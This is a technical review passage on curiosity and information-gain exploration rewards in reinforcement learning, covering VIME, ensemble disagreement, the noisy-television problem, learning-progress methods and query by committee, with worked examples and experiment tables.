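The screen has the most uncertain result of the four, since 16 equally likely patterns have an entropy of log₂ 16 = 4 bits. But the agent would be just as uncertain about the pattern if it knew how the lever worked, so looking at the screen would teach it nothing about the lever. For C, the agent thinks the door is equally likely to open or stay shut, which is one bit of uncertainty. It would know the result if it knew which hypothesis was true, so it expects to learn one bit. The first form gives the same answer, because the agent starts with one bit of uncertainty about the hypotheses and has none left after seeing either result.

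When the environment is deterministic, the second term is zero under every hypothesis, so the most informative action is the one whose result the agent can predict least well when it averages over its hypotheses.

An unreliable mechanism lowers the value of C. Suppose the lever does the opposite of what the true hypothesis predicts on one pull in ten. The agent's prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit, but 0.47 bits would remain even if the agent knew which hypothesis was true, so the pull is worth 0.53 bits. If the door opens, the probability of H1 rises to 0.9, and a second pull is worth 0.21 bits.

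If the door then stays shut on the second pull, the two results cancel out and the probability of H1 returns to one half. The entropy over the hypotheses rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. Measured as a reduction in entropy, the information gained is negative, even though the result corrected a premature conclusion. For this reason, researchers often score a single observed result with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probabilities have moved in any direction and is never negative. Here it is 0.74 bits. The two measures are equivalent for an agent evaluating an action before taking it, because both average 0.21 bits over the two possible results.

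### A lever that works with an unknown probability

An agent often has a range of hypotheses to test instead of a definite rule. Suppose a second lever opens a hatch with some fixed probability θ, and before the first pull the agent considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

The agent's overall prediction for the first pull is an even chance, which has an entropy of 1 bit. If it knew θ, the remaining entropy would be −θ log₂ θ − (1 − θ) log₂(1 − θ). That is 1 bit at θ = 1/2 and zero at either end. Its average over all values of θ is

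∫₀¹ [−θ log₂ θ − (1 − θ) log₂(1 − θ)] dθ = 1 / (2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72 bits.

The first pull is therefore worth 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. After n pulls of which k opened the hatch, the agent predicts that the next pull will open it with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2), the add-one rule from the table of counts. The same calculation then gives the value of later pulls.

| Results so far | Entropy of the predicted result | Average entropy if the agent knew θ | Value of the next pull |
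|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 bits |
| Opened once | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.20 bits |
| Opened twice | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.15 bits |
| Opened 5 times in 10 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.06 bits |
| Opened 50 times in 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.007 bits |

In the last row, the result of a pull is as unpredictable as it was at the start, yet another pull is worth almost nothing because the agent has already learned that the hatch is close to a coin toss. After many pulls, the value of another pull is roughly 0.72 divided by the number already made. Doubling the number of pulls halves this value but reduces a count bonus of 1/√N by only about 30%.

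The screen behaves the same way if the agent does not know the probabilities of its 16 patterns. If every set of probabilities is equally likely beforehand, the first look gives an expected 0.57 bits of information, slightly more than the unreliable lever. After 400 looks spread evenly over the patterns, the next gives about 0.03 bits. An agent that chooses by expected information gain will therefore study the screen for a while and then leave it, whereas Tarbouriech and colleagues' agent keeps returning because it aims for equally accurate probabilities everywhere.

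### Why an agent must value a sequence as a whole

Suppose the agent is already holding the key. Pulling the lever now would teach it nothing. Putting the key down would also teach it nothing, because the agent knows the key will end up on the floor. Putting the key down and then pulling the lever would teach it 1 bit. An agent that looks only one step ahead expects to learn nothing from any action, so it has no reason to prefer putting the key down, the step that makes the test possible.

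Adding up what each action would teach on its own can also overstate what a plan would teach. Suppose there is a second lever on the opposite wall, and the agent assumes it follows the same rule as the first. Pulling either lever alone would teach the agent 1 bit, but pulling both would also teach it only 1 bit, because the first pull reveals the rule for both.

The correct value of a sequence of T transitions counts each one given those before it:

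I(θ; s₁, …, s_T | D) = sum over t of I(θ; s_t | s₁, …, s_{t−1}, D).

Here I is the mutual information, which equals the expected information gain, and each term uses the probabilities the agent would have after the earlier steps. Little and Sommer (2011) showed in simulations that the need for such planning depends on how freely the agent can move. When its body or surroundings restrict where it can go next, it has to coordinate its actions to learn efficiently. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, derived an optimal way to explore for a broad class of environments. Their agent keeps a probability distribution over possible dynamics and plans to reduce its uncertainty.

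Exact planning soon becomes impossible because four actions over 15 steps give more than a billion sequences, and in a random environment each sequence branches further with every possible result. Most later systems use the information gain of each transition as an intrinsic reward and leave the planning to a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns to take unrewarded steps if they lead to rewarded ones.

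### VIME: information gain for a neural network

The calculations so far need a list of hypotheses or a convenient formula, which neural networks lack. In *VIME*, Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016) approximated information gain so that it could be used as a bonus for networks in continuous control. They pointed out that Walker2D, a simulated walking robot, needs 26 numbers to describe its state and action, so a table with only ten bins per number would have 10²⁶ entries.

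An ordinary neural network has one value for each weight. VIME uses a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight has a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Drawing one value from every curve gives a complete network, so the curves together represent a whole population of networks, and each of these is a hypothesis about the dynamics. The method repeats these steps:

1. Act with the current policy and store each transition in a memory that holds the latest 100,000.
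2. For each transition, calculate how a single training step on that transition alone would shift the curves.
3. Measure the shift as the KL divergence between the new curves and the old ones. This is the approximate information gain.
4. Divide it by the median information gain of recent trajectories.
5. Multiply the result by a weight η and add it to the task reward.
6. Update the policy on the combined reward, and retrain the Bayesian network on random samples from the memory.

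If a transition moves the mean of one weight by Δμ and leaves its standard deviation σ unchanged, it adds ½(Δμ/σ)² nats to the KL divergence (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). A shift of 0.1 adds 0.005 nats when σ = 1 and 0.5 nats when σ = 0.1. A transition therefore gets a large bonus when it shifts a weight that already had a small standard deviation. The formula is this simple because VIME treats the weights as independent, which also means that its weight distributions cannot represent a belief such as "either this weight is high or that one is, but not both".

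In a small demonstration, Houthooft and colleagues trained a Bayesian network on one range of inputs, then introduced data from outside that range just before the 10,000th training step. The KL divergence jumped at once, then fell as the network learned to fit the new points.

The main experiments used tasks that give no reward until the agent has nearly succeeded. A car had to escape from a valley, a cart had to swing a pole upright, and a simulated cheetah had to run more than five units forward. Houthooft and colleagues ran each method with 10 random seeds and reported the median. An agent that only added random noise to its movements almost never reached the goal in these tasks, and a bonus for prediction error also did badly. VIME reached the goal in most cases. It also made progress on a harder task in which a two-link robot must learn to swim before it can collect anything. In the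 simple pole-balancing task, where reward comes from the start, better exploration made no difference.

These results show that the bonus helps an agent find reward. Houthooft and colleagues did not report whether VIME's dynamics model ended up more accurate than the others, so it is unclear whether VIME is the better way to learn the dynamics.

The agent can calculate the bonus only after it has seen the next state, so it cannot use the bonus to compare actions it has not yet tried. Another limitation is that dividing by the median in step 4 keeps the bonus at about the same size even as every gain shrinks. Houthooft and colleagues argue that this is harmless because, once the model has learned everything, all transitions earn about the same bonus and it no longer favours any of them.

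### A bonus that the agent can calculate in advance

Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, address both limits. Their bonus is the second form of the expected information gain, which needs only predictions. With an ensemble of M networks, each of which predicts a probability distribution over next states, the bonus is

EIG(s, a) ≈ H[average of the M predictions] − average of the M separate entropies.

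The networks stand in for the hypotheses, so the bonus measures their disagreement. If they all predict the same wide spread of outcomes, the two terms cancel and the bonus is zero. Since the formula does not involve the actual next state, the agent can apply it to transitions it has only simulated.

Caron and colleagues also prove that an information-gain bonus goes to zero as data accumulate. They assume that the next state equals some unknown function of the state and action plus random noise, and that the agent's prior gives some probability to functions close to the true one. With more data, the agent's probabilities concentrate around the true function, so further transitions hardly change them. The total reward that the agent maximises then approaches the original task reward. A bonus for prediction error has no such guarantee in a random environment, because the error never falls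 below the noise.

How fast the bonus shrinks depends on the problem. For Gaussian processes, a common family of models, the reported rate is n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the number of transitions, d is the number of dimensions and α measures how smooth the dynamics are. With d = 3 and α = 1.5, the rate is n^(−1/4), so the bonus needs 10,000 times as much data to fall to a tenth. With d = 12 and the same α, it needs ten billion times as much. This rate is for data collected passively, and choosing the data well can sometimes improve on it.

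The proof also assumes that the data allow the agent to identify the true dynamics, but an agent that only flips the coin in Young's example never gets such data. A low bonus in the places an agent has visited therefore does not show that it has learned the dynamics elsewhere.

Caron and colleagues tested the theory by adding random noise to Mountain Car, a task in which a car has to escape from a valley. In one version the noise was the same everywhere, and in the other it was stronger at high speed and near the bottom of the valley. Under a random policy, expected information gain fell towards zero in both versions, but prediction error and the entropy of the prediction levelled off well above zero.

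They then let the agent plan with their algorithm, PTS-BE, which uses the learned model to simulate ten trajectories of 100 steps each, adds the bonus to every simulated transition and trains the policy on these transitions. Each run lasted 1,000 real steps, and the table shows how many of 20 runs reached the goal.

| Bonus used in planning | Same noise everywhere | Noise varies with the state |
|---|---|---|
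| Expected information gain | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The entropy bonus leaves out the second term of the formula, and without that term the agent succeeded about half as often. Planning mattered as much, since an agent with the same information-gain bonus but no simulated trajectories scored −1,000 in the constant-noise version, the lowest possible return. An agent acting at random needed about 10,000 steps to visit 90% of the states and still did not solve the task.

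A second set of experiments, in mazes, again tested planning and the bonus separately. Planning alone helped little, and the bonus alone did not match the combination. In a chain of 50 states, Caron and colleagues compared ensembles of networks with Gaussian processes, which calculate the agent's uncertainty much more exactly but performed only marginally better. That is encouraging for ensembles, though a chain is an easy test. As with VIME, these experiments measured coverage and reward, not the accuracy of the finished model.

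### Paying only once for the same lesson

PTS-BE adds a bonus for every simulated step using the networks as they stand, and the networks do not learn during the simulation. A plan that passes the same uncertain spot ten times therefore collects the bonus ten times. This is the problem of the two levers again. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, correct for it in plans of about 15 steps. Their reward for step t is

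r_t = log(disagreement at step t + allowance for noise − part already explained by earlier steps).

The agent gets the last quantity by comparing how the networks disagree at different steps. Suppose network 1 predicts a higher value than the rest and network 2 a lower one, both at one step and at a later one. The first result would then largely show which network to trust at the later step, so that step receives little reward. If the two patterns of disagreement are unrelated, the later step keeps its full reward.

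Joseph and colleagues tested the reward on twelve tasks in grid mazes and simulated robotics, five of which had random noise that the agent's actions could trigger. They compared it with an agent that used the same ensemble but scored each step separately. In a maze of seven rooms, the corrected reward led to about ten times as many successes. The gains were large where consecutive steps tended to test the same gap in the agent's knowledge, as when a four-legged robot learns to walk. Simpler rewards were faster on a small task where most methods quickly tried everything. In one maze without noise, a method that spreads its visits evenly had about twice as many successes as the corrected reward, but it had almost none when the researchers added noise.

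### The cost of computing a posterior

Computing information gain requires the posterior, the agent's updated probabilities over its hypotheses. The posterior is easy to compute in small problems but can take too much computation in large ones, which is the usual objection to information gain. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, a program can list every possible code, remove those that contradict the answers so far, and calculate the probability of each possible answer from the codes that remain. A program cannot list every setting of a neural network's thousands of weights. A Gaussian process has an exact posterior, but the work grows with the cube of the number of transitions, so 10,000 transitions take on the order of 10¹² operations. Summarising them with 500 representative points, a standard remedy, reduces that to about 10⁸. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model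 Learning with Progress Curiosity*, thought information gain was sound in principle but hard to estimate in problems with many continuous dimensions.

*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) proposes using a pseudo-count for what the agent has yet to learn and a separate penalty for noise, instead of a posterior. This takes little compute, but a pseudo-count cannot distinguish C from D in the lever room.

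In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on records from many environments drawn from the same family. The trained transformer predicts the next state from the history in its input, without any change to its weights, so reading a longer history takes the place of updating a posterior. The reward for an observation is how much better the transformer predicts everything that came later when that observation is in the history than when it is masked.

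Elmoznino and colleagues prove that in random environments where one state leads to the next, no reward built from a finite number of such predictions always equals the information gain. This is because observing the agent's current state helps predict its next state, even if it teaches nothing about the rules, which adds an extra term to their formula. When earlier tests don't affect the results of later ones, as in Mastermind, the extra term disappears and the reward approaches the true information gain as the record gets longer. In three environments of that kind, policies trained on the reward collected informative data, even when the researchers added noise. A transformer trained on random behaviour may still predict badly on the unusual histories that a good explorer produces.

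Caron and colleagues accept the extra computation because it reduces the number of real transitions needed. This trade is worthwhile when an agent needs to learn from few transitions, as in ARC-AGI-3.

### Dependence on the prior

An expected information gain is an average over what the agent already considers possible, so a bad prior gives bad values. If the agent starts out 99% sure of H1, it expects only 0.08 bits from pulling the lever without the key. It prefers a first look at an unfamiliar screen, which it expects to yield 0.57 bits. If it is completely sure of H1, it expects zero bits from the decisive test, even if H1 is false. Elmoznino and colleagues note that the score equals the real expected gain only if the prior matches the distribution the environments come from.

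This matters more for exploration than for ordinary statistics. Enough data usually corrects a poor prior, but in exploration the prior also determines which data the agent collects. Overconfidence short of certainty normally only delays learning. As the screen becomes familiar, its value drops below 0.08 bits, and an agent with no other goal then turns to the lever. An agent that gives the truth zero probability cannot recover. MacKay warned in 1992 that his criteria assume a correct set of hypotheses, "which may prove to be their main weakness".

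The score also depends on what kind of information the agent values. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a fair die. An agent that values information about the current state of the world gains log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits from every throw by learning which face is up, so it can keep earning reward forever. An agent that values information about the dynamics gains nothing more once it knows that the die is fair.

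## Why does seeking surprise fail, and does seeking learning progress repair it?

An agent can avoid computing a posterior by using its prediction error as the reward. Large errors occur where the model is poor, so an agent that seeks them should collect the data its model lacks. Schmidhuber, in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, traces such agents to 1990.

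For a model that predicts probabilities, the error is the surprise, −log₂ p(s′ | s, a). A next state gives 0 bits of surprise if the model assigned it a probability of 1, and 4 bits if the model assigned it a probability of 1/16. Many networks predict a single next state and use the squared distance between the prediction and the outcome in place of surprise. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* explains that this squared distance corresponds to the surprise of a model that predicts a bell curve of fixed width.

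### The curiosity module

Prediction error is a poor guide to exploration when an agent observes images. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model can predict where every leaf will be, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching, although the leaves do not matter to it. They argue that an agent should predict only what it can control and what can affect it.

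Their curiosity module tries to do this with three neural networks:

1. An encoder, φ, turns each image into a list of 288 numbers, called features.
2. An inverse model takes the features of s and s′ and guesses which action the agent took between them.
3. A forward model takes the features of s and the action, and predicts the features of s′.

The reward is the forward model's error,

r = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²,

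where φ̂(s′) is the prediction, φ(s′) is what the encoder produced from the real image, and η sets the scale. With two features, a prediction of (1, 0) and an outcome of (1, 2) give a squared distance of 4 and a reward of 2η.

The encoder is trained to help the inverse model predict the agent's action. Leaves do not help predict whether the agent turned left or right, so the encoder is not trained to record them. The inverse model also prevents a trivial solution. If the encoder were trained only to reduce the forward model's error, it could give every image the same features, which the forward model would then predict perfectly.

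Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a first-person game with nine connected rooms, where the only reward is for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, the learning algorithm never found it without curiosity and always found it with the module. VIME, the information-gain bonus of Houthooft and colleagues, averaged 46%, but that figure came from another paper that used a different learning algorithm. From 350 steps away, the module succeeded in 66% of runs, while curiosity based on raw pixels never did. When white noise replaced 40% of the image, the module still reached a perfect score from the 270-step start, but the pixel version did much worse than it had without the noise.

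### The noisy television

The noise in that test did not depend on what the agent did. The screen in the lever room is harder to ignore because the agent chooses whether to look at it. The table gives the surprise the agent should expect from each action, assuming the room resets after every try.

| Action | Expected surprise at the next try | Total over 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| A. Cross the familiar tile | 0 bits | 0 bits |
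| B. Look at the screen | 4 bits | 400 bits |
| C. Pull the lever without the key | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| D. Pull the lever with the key | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In C only the first pull can surprise the agent, but the screen gives 4 bits of surprise every time the agent looks at it. Expected surprise is expected information gain without the second term, which subtracts the surprise that comes from randomness. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* states the general result that, with a perfect model, the average reward for a transition is its entropy, so the agent seeks the transitions with the highest entropy.

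According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the problem appeared as soon as researchers tried rewarding agents for prediction error in random environments in the early 1990s. It became known as the noisy-television problem, after the example of an agent in front of a television showing static.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* tested the television example in a simulated maze. The study first trained agents on prediction error alone, with no game reward, in 54 environments. Agents using the inverse model's features outscored a random player in 75% of the 48 Atari games among them. Those games contain little randomness, so they did not expose the television problem. The researchers, who included Pathak, then used a 3D maze of nine rooms, with the agent starting in the first and a reward in the ninth. An agent without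 curiosity never reached the reward, while an agent with curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel, learning slowed drastically, both with the inverse model's features and with features from a random network. Some agents still learned to reach the reward eventually if the experiment ran long enough.

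The curiosity module failed here because the agent's own action caused the randomness. The inverse model can infer from two images that the agent pressed the remote control only by detecting that the channel changed. The encoder processes each image separately, so its features must distinguish one channel from another. The forward model cannot predict the features of the next channel because that channel is chosen at random.

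Hou, An and Du (2025) measured this damage in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, using a version of the Mountain Car task in which one extra control freezes the car and replaces its readings with random numbers. An agent with the inverse model's features visited 91% of the possible states without that control and 13% with it. Elmoznino and colleagues add that such features also work badly when the state depends on a long history, and they consider finding features that resist noise an open problem.

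This can happen even when the environment isn't random. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* notes that a weak learning algorithm, a model too simple for the task or missing information about the state has the same effect. Novelty bonuses have a similar problem if the agent computes them from its observations. In an example from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, the agent can either keep a changing display active or make an inspection from which it would learn something about the world. Over a long enough period, a pseudo-count bonus rewards the display more because it shows more distinct labels.

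### Rewarding improvement

Schmidhuber proposed an answer in 1991. The agent should earn a reward when its model gets better, which he compares to an infant who is bored both by what it already understands and by what it cannot understand at all. After each training step, the reward is

r = C(old model, history) − C(new model, history),

where C measures how badly a model predicts everything the agent has seen. It can be a sum of squared errors or the number of bits needed to record the history with the model's help, and the model can be anything that makes predictions, even a hypothesis written in words.

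The agent must score the old and new models on the same data. If it scored the old model on earlier experience and the new one on later experience, it could earn a reward without learning anything, by walking from a noisy room to a quiet one. On the same data, the first pull of the lever in C earns 1 bit, because the old model gave the result a probability of 1/2 and the new model gives it 1. The screen earns nothing once the model has the right probabilities.

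Testing two models on the whole history after every step takes more computation as the history grows. The shortcut that takes the least computation is to train the model on the latest transition and measure how much the error on that transition fell. This shortcut overstates progress on noise such as the screen's. Suppose the agent's model of the screen is a table of counts, and it has seen each of the 16 patterns 25 times. The table gives every pattern a probability of 26/416, or 1/16. After one more look, the probability of the pattern just seen rises to 27/417. The surprise of that look falls by 0.05 bits, whichever pattern appeared, though the model has only memorised part of the noise. The same update lowers the total surprise over the whole history by about 0.027 bits, close to the expected information gain of 0.03 bits, because it also makes the other 15 patterns slightly less probable.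 The bias is much larger early in training. On the very first look, the shortcut gives a reward of 0.91 bits for the screen, nearly as much as for the decisive pull of the lever.

### Comparing the model with an older copy

In 2017, Pathak and colleagues wrote that there were "no known computationally feasible mechanisms for measuring learning progress" and did not pursue the idea. Kim and colleagues proposed such a mechanism in 2020.

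The established method, which Kim and colleagues call δ-Progress, rewards the agent by how much better its current model predicts a new transition than a copy of the model from δ updates ago. The agent has to keep δ copies in memory, and they found more than three impractical for large networks. But copies one to three updates apart are nearly identical, so the difference in how well they predict is a weak signal.

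Their own method, γ-Progress, keeps a single old model and lets it follow the current one slowly. After every update, each weight of the old model changes by the rule

θ_old ← γ · θ_old + (1 − γ) · θ_new,

and the reward for a transition is the old model's error minus the new model's error. They set γ to 0.9995, so the old model is an average of past versions that are about 2,000 updates old, yet it takes up no more memory than one extra copy.

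In their test, the agent sits in the middle of a virtual room and can only turn. The room has four quarters, and the agent sees what happens in at most one at a time. In the "Mixture" room, one quarter has a still object, another has an object that moves back and forth, a third has an object that moves at random, and the fourth has a more lifelike behaviour, such as one ball chasing another or a ball hiding when the agent looks at it. In the "Noise" room, three of the quarters have random movement and the fourth has a lifelike behaviour. The researchers tried eight lifelike behaviours, four predictable and four partly random.

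They judged each agent by its model's final error on test cases they had prepared, such as objects in new places. The scores in the table compare each agent with one that turned at random, so a score of 2 means half the random agent's error. Of the eight lifelike behaviours, the second-to-last column counts those for which the agent divided its attention much as the random agent did, and the last column counts those for which it watched noise significantly more.

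| Reward | Score, Mixture room | Score, Noise room | No clear preference | Fixed on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ-Progress | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 | 0 |
| δ-Progress (δ = 1) | 2.20 | 2.46 | 7 | 0 |
| Random network distillation | 1.25 | 0.85 | 2 | 4 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0 | 8 |

The agent with γ-Progress turned to the lifelike behaviour early, watched it while its predictions improved, and then watched it less. The test provides unusually direct evidence because it measured how accurate the agent's model became. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the standard errors on the two γ-Progress scores are 3.57 and 5.29, and the researchers report the best five of ten runs for each method. They also gave the agent the objects' positions instead of images, along with information about which objects influence one another.

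### Progress in what the agent remembers

The NDIGO agent in *World Discovery Models* (Azar, Piot and colleagues, 2019) compares two predictions instead of two versions of its model. It predicts an observation a few steps ahead, once without its latest observation and once with it, and its reward is how much the latest observation reduced the error. Television static does not help predict later static, so both errors are large and the reward is about zero.

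In one experiment, an agent had 400 steps to explore an environment with a still object in one room and an object that jumped about at random in another. An agent rewarded for prediction error watched the jumping object for 158 steps on average and almost never saw the still one. An agent rewarded for improvement over a recent copy of its model did little better than one acting at random, watching the still object for 27 steps and the jumping one for 23. NDIGO, predicting four steps ahead, watched the still object for 300 steps and the jumping one for about one step.

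Whether NDIGO ignores a random object can depend on how far ahead it predicts. When the object moved one cell at a time, versions that predicted one or two steps ahead watched it for more than 350 of the 400 steps, because seeing its current position helped to predict its next one. Only the four-step version ignored it. But in a separate maze, only the one-step and two-step versions reached the last room, so no single setting worked best everywhere. NDIGO also rewards the agent for learning facts about the current state, such as where an object is in this episode. An agent can keep learning such facts without learning any more about the dynamics, just as it can keep seeing the results of new throws of a die it already knows is fair.

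### Learning Progress Monitoring

An estimate of progress is a small difference between two errors, and in a noisy environment each error depends on chance. If an agent compares the error it made yesterday on one random picture with the error it makes today on another, it may record a gain or a loss when the model has not changed. Hou and colleagues address this by learning what error to expect. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, uses two networks:

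1. A dynamics model predicts the next observation, and the agent retrains it on its stored transitions at regular intervals.
2. An error model learns, from the 100 or so most recent errors, how large the dynamics model's error was before its last update for a given observation and action.

The reward is

r = (error that the error model expects) − (error that the dynamics model makes now),

with both errors on a logarithmic scale. On static, the dynamics model is as wrong after an update as before, so the reward averages zero. The agent computes the reward before it trains on the new transition, so it avoids the bias in the cheap shortcut. Because of the logarithm, halving an error earns the same reward whether the error was large or small.

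Hou and colleagues prove that, if the noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain. They also prove that, under a further condition, one is zero exactly when the other is. The lower bound allows a large reward for a small gain, so it doesn't support their description of the reward as rising with information gain. Their proof that the error model is necessary also has a gap. It relies on the old model fitting the data better than the new one, which cannot happen if the new model is the best possible fit, as they assume elsewhere. Real networks are only approximately the best fit, so the error model may still help in practice.

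The first test used images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to the same image, and an image of a 1 led to a random image of another digit. The reward for both kinds of transition fell to zero after about 150 training steps. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* predicts the amount of noise and subtracts it from the error. Its reward took about 400 steps to reach zero and was higher for the random transitions until then.

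The second test was a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit and no task reward. Hou and colleagues ran three versions of it, one without noise, one with a wall that showed static, and one with an idle action that replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Their method visited an average of 1,348 places across the three versions, 95 more than the next best method. It came first in both noisy versions, with 1,434 and 1,340 places. In the version without noise, a method that rewards distance from remembered states did best, with 1,276.

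The Mountain Car experiment compared more methods. The table gives the share of states that each visited, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Without the noise control | With the noise control |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance from remembered states | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
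| Prediction error minus predicted noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error with inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning Progress Monitoring's exploration fell the least when noise was available, but it explored less than several rivals when there was none. In the noisy version, it led the disagreement method by less than the standard deviation across its own runs, which was 14.6 points.

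On three Atari games, each with and without noise, it scored highest in four of the six settings, and noise never lowered its score by more than 5%. In Montezuma's Revenge it began to earn meaningful rewards within 20 million steps, while the other methods needed more than 40 million. These tests measure states visited and points scored. Hou and colleagues do not report whether the agent learned a more accurate model of any of these environments.

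### Curiosity-Critic

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from Schmidhuber's full objective, which credits each training step with the improvement on everything the agent has seen. They show that the sum over a whole training run simplifies. Suppose the model's error on one transition is 5 when the agent meets it, then 4, 3 and finally 1. The improvements are 1, 1 and 2, which add up to 4, the first error minus the last. The steps in between cancel, and the same happens for every transition. So the agent can credit each transition, when it meets it, with

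r = (error now) − (error at the end of training).

The agent does not know the second quantity in advance, so a small additional network, the critic, estimates it from the errors that remain after each training step. For pure noise, this quantity is the error that no training can remove. Bhaskara and Wang argue that the critic learns faster than the world model because it only has to learn how hard a transition is to predict, not what will happen.

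The earlier rewards are special cases of this formula. If the agent assumes that the final error is always zero, the reward is prediction error, which is correct in a deterministic environment. If it uses the error after a single training step as the final error, the reward is one-step progress, an approximation that takes little compute.

The test environment is a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in the left half shows a fixed picture of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the right half shows a new random picture at every visit. The agent starts in the noisy right half and moves for 35,000 steps. The world model predicts what each cell shows, and its final score is its average error on the learnable left half. The table gives the average of five runs.

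| Reward | Final error | Time in the learnable half, last 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Random network distillation on the picture | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Random network distillation on the position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Curiosity-Critic, one stored estimate per cell | 1.91 | 32.0% |
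| Curiosity-Critic, neural network | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| True noise level given to the agent | 1.74 | 95.3% |

One-step progress did worse than random movement, which supports the objection that a single measurement is too noisy. The neural critic estimated the error on the noisy cells to within 5% of its true level after 400 steps. The world model's error fell below 3 after 13,400 steps with the neural critic and after 34,400 with one-step progress.

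Random movement does well in this test because the grid has no walls and the agent starts next to the learnable half. Bhaskara and Wang expect it to do much worse in a maze. They attribute the visit-count agent's poor result to the time it spent on noisy cells, but it spent more time in the learnable half than the random agent and still finished with more than twice the error. The order of visits may also matter, since the model trained on one transition at a time and could forget what it had learned earlier. The test is also small and artificial. The agent's moves are fully predictable, so the model learns only what each place looks like, not what actions do. Bhaskara and Wang say they do not yet know how the method behaves with more complex observations.

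### Untried actions and slow lessons

Before the agent pulls the lever without the key, it has no errors on that transition to compare, so its measured progress for C is zero, the same as for the tile, the screen and D. The first pull gives a reward of 1 bit, after which there is nothing left to learn, so the reward comes too late to guide the one choice that mattered.

Schmidhuber replies that an agent can generalise from the progress it has made elsewhere. He imagines a room with red and blue boxes. Every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains noise. After opening a few of each, the agent learns to choose an unopened red box next. In the same way, an agent that had learned something from each of several levers would try a new lever before it looked at another screen. This would not help it choose between C and D, however, because both are first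 pulls of the same lever. The agent can tell that one of them is a test only from the predictions of H1 and H2.

An agent often first visits a part of its environment for reasons other than learning progress. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, every cell starts with a value of 3.0, so the agent prefers an untried cell to one whose rewards have fallen below 3.0. It also moves at random on 30% of its steps. Progress then mainly determines how soon the agent leaves.

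Learning progress is also hard to detect when learning is slow. If a model's error on a transition falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 10,000 updates, the errors of two successive versions differ by only 0.0001, which is easily lost in the noise. The error of a copy 2,000 updates old differs from the current model's by 0.2. That is why γ-Progress succeeded where δ-Progress showed no clear preference. But if the copy is very old, the agent keeps earning reward after it has nothing more to learn. Kim and colleagues treat γ as a trade-off between giving up too early and being too optimistic, and they used the same value in all their experiments. Learning Progress Monitoring compares successive updates, so it may have trouble with slow learning, and the learnable transition in its digit test was an easy one, an image that stays the same.

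An older copy does not help if the error stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly, as it can when the agent first has to find the right rule. Curiosity-Critic can make a similar mistake. Bhaskara and Wang point out that if the critic underestimates the noise in some place, the reward there stays high, so the agent returns and the extra data correct the estimate. If the critic overestimates the noise, the reward is zero and the agent has no reason to come back. The estimate can then improve only through random visits or through what the critic learns from similar places.

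The reward also depends on what the current model can learn. If the agent's description of the state leaves out a key that the lever needs, the lever seems to work at random, and the error stops falling once the model has learned how often it works. Bhaskara and Wang consider it efficient to leave such a transition alone, because a model with limited capacity should use it on what it can learn. But the lever's irregular behaviour is the only clue that something is missing from the description, and an agent trying to discover how the room works needs that clue. Rewarding prediction error would have kept the agent at the lever, as it does at the screen, while rewarding learning progress sends it away from both.

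## What does disagreement between models reveal?

Measured learning progress is zero for every action the agent has not yet tried, so the agent cannot use it to choose between pulling the lever with the key and pulling it without. Disagreement between models can guide this choice because the agent computes it from predictions alone. The agent trains several models on the same transitions and looks for an action whose result they predict differently. In a deterministic environment, at most one of those predictions can be right, so trying the action will show that at least one model is wrong.

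### Query by committee

The idea comes from research on learners that choose their own questions. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992), in *Query by Committee*, studied a learner that must find a hidden rule by asking a teacher yes-or-no questions. Their procedure repeats three steps:

1. Draw an even number of rules at random from all the rules that fit the teacher's answers so far. These rules form the committee.
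2. Search for a question to which half the committee would answer yes and the other half no.
3. Put the question to the teacher, add the answer to the data, and draw a new committee.

The best yes-or-no question cuts the set of remaining rules in half, which gives one bit of information. A learner usually cannot measure that set, but if a large committee splits evenly on a question, the whole set probably does too.

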